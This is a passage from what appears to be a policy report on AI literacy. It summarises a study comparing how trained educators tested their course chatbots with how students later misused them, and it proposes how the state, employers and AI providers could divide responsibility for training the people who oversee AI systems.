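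In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at what people did after their training instead of asking them. They studied 87 higher-education educators who took an online course called AI for Learning. The full course takes about 36 hours over nine weeks and teaches what AI can and cannot do, how to write instructions for it, and how to evaluate its answers.

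As an assignment, the educators built chatbots for their own work, such as a physics tutor or a guide to course rules. They wrote the instructions in plain English on a platform called Playlab, which recorded every conversation. The educators built 214 chatbots and released 36 to students and staff. Between February 2025 and July 2026, the educators, their colleagues and these users exchanged 17,407 messages with the chatbots. An AI model sorted the messages into categories, and the researchers checked a tenth of its work by hand.

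| What the course taught | What the educators did |
|---|---|
| What AI can do | All of the instructions they wrote gave the chatbot a task that AI can do |
| What AI cannot do | 71% dealt with at least one limitation, but only 10% with the risk that AI makes things up |
| Ethics and privacy | 40% mentioned an ethical issue, but fewer than 2% mentioned confidentiality |
| Writing instructions | About 90% gave the chatbot a role and some background, but only 31% gave it examples to follow |
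| Evaluating answers | They repeatedly tested and improved 14% of the chatbots, and did no real testing on 19% |

The educators' template had spaces for the role and the background but not for examples. The course taught all three, so the template probably explains much of the difference. A benefits office could use the same effect by adding a line to its review form where caseworkers record which document they checked.

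The educators mostly tested the chatbots as a cooperative student would use them. They had tried 91% of the ordinary kinds of request that users later made. But users also tried to get answers to their homework, have essays written for them or break the chatbot's rules. The researchers counted each kind of misuse once per chatbot and found 23 cases. The educators had tested for only 6 of these (26%).

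Giving away answers accounted for 38% of the failures that users encountered, but only 4% of those that educators had seen in testing. In 92% of these cases, the educators had already instructed the chatbot not to give direct answers, but most had not checked whether the instruction worked.

More testing did not make the chatbots fail less. With only 36 chatbots in use, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but Xiao and colleagues suspect that the educators were testing the wrong things. They recommend having trainees test each kind of misuse that earlier users tried. Similar practice helped the students in Berlin, who worked with the failures they would later face.

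The study did not assess the educators before the course, so it shows how they behaved after training but not what the training changed. Without the course, they might have tested even less. They were also building chatbots, whereas an operator usually reviews the output of a system that somebody else built. The method is the easiest part to apply to operators. A deployer can record what staff do after a course and compare the errors they check for with the errors that occur.

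### A division of labour

The state is the best provider of general AI literacy because everybody can use it, employers have the least reason to pay for it, and an online course costs little per person once it exists. At Linköping University, one student working a fifth of full time eventually managed most of the daily work for thousands of learners, with some help from other staff. The state should spend the savings on reaching people whom online courses miss, through libraries, job centres and adult education classes. Public money can also pay for the time employees spend training. In 2021 and 2022, Italy gave firms a tax credit for training in digital technologies that covered employees' wages while they trained, at a higher rate for disadvantaged workers. Firms may, however, claim the money for training they would have provided anyway.

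Employers should teach their operators how to oversee the system they use, because employers have its case files for practice. A free course can replace the introductory part of this training, which leaves more of the budget for practice on wrong outputs and for testing. Small employers will struggle to do this alone. Norway's government works with employers' and workers' organisations on training for particular industries, including municipal care. Towns that use the same benefits software could likewise share practice cases.

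The provider that built the system should give deployers examples of the system's wrong outputs, because it hears about mistakes from all its customers, while each deployer sees only its own. It should supply new examples whenever an update changes which cases the system gets wrong. The provider should not decide whether operators are competent, because it has an interest in making its product look easy to oversee.
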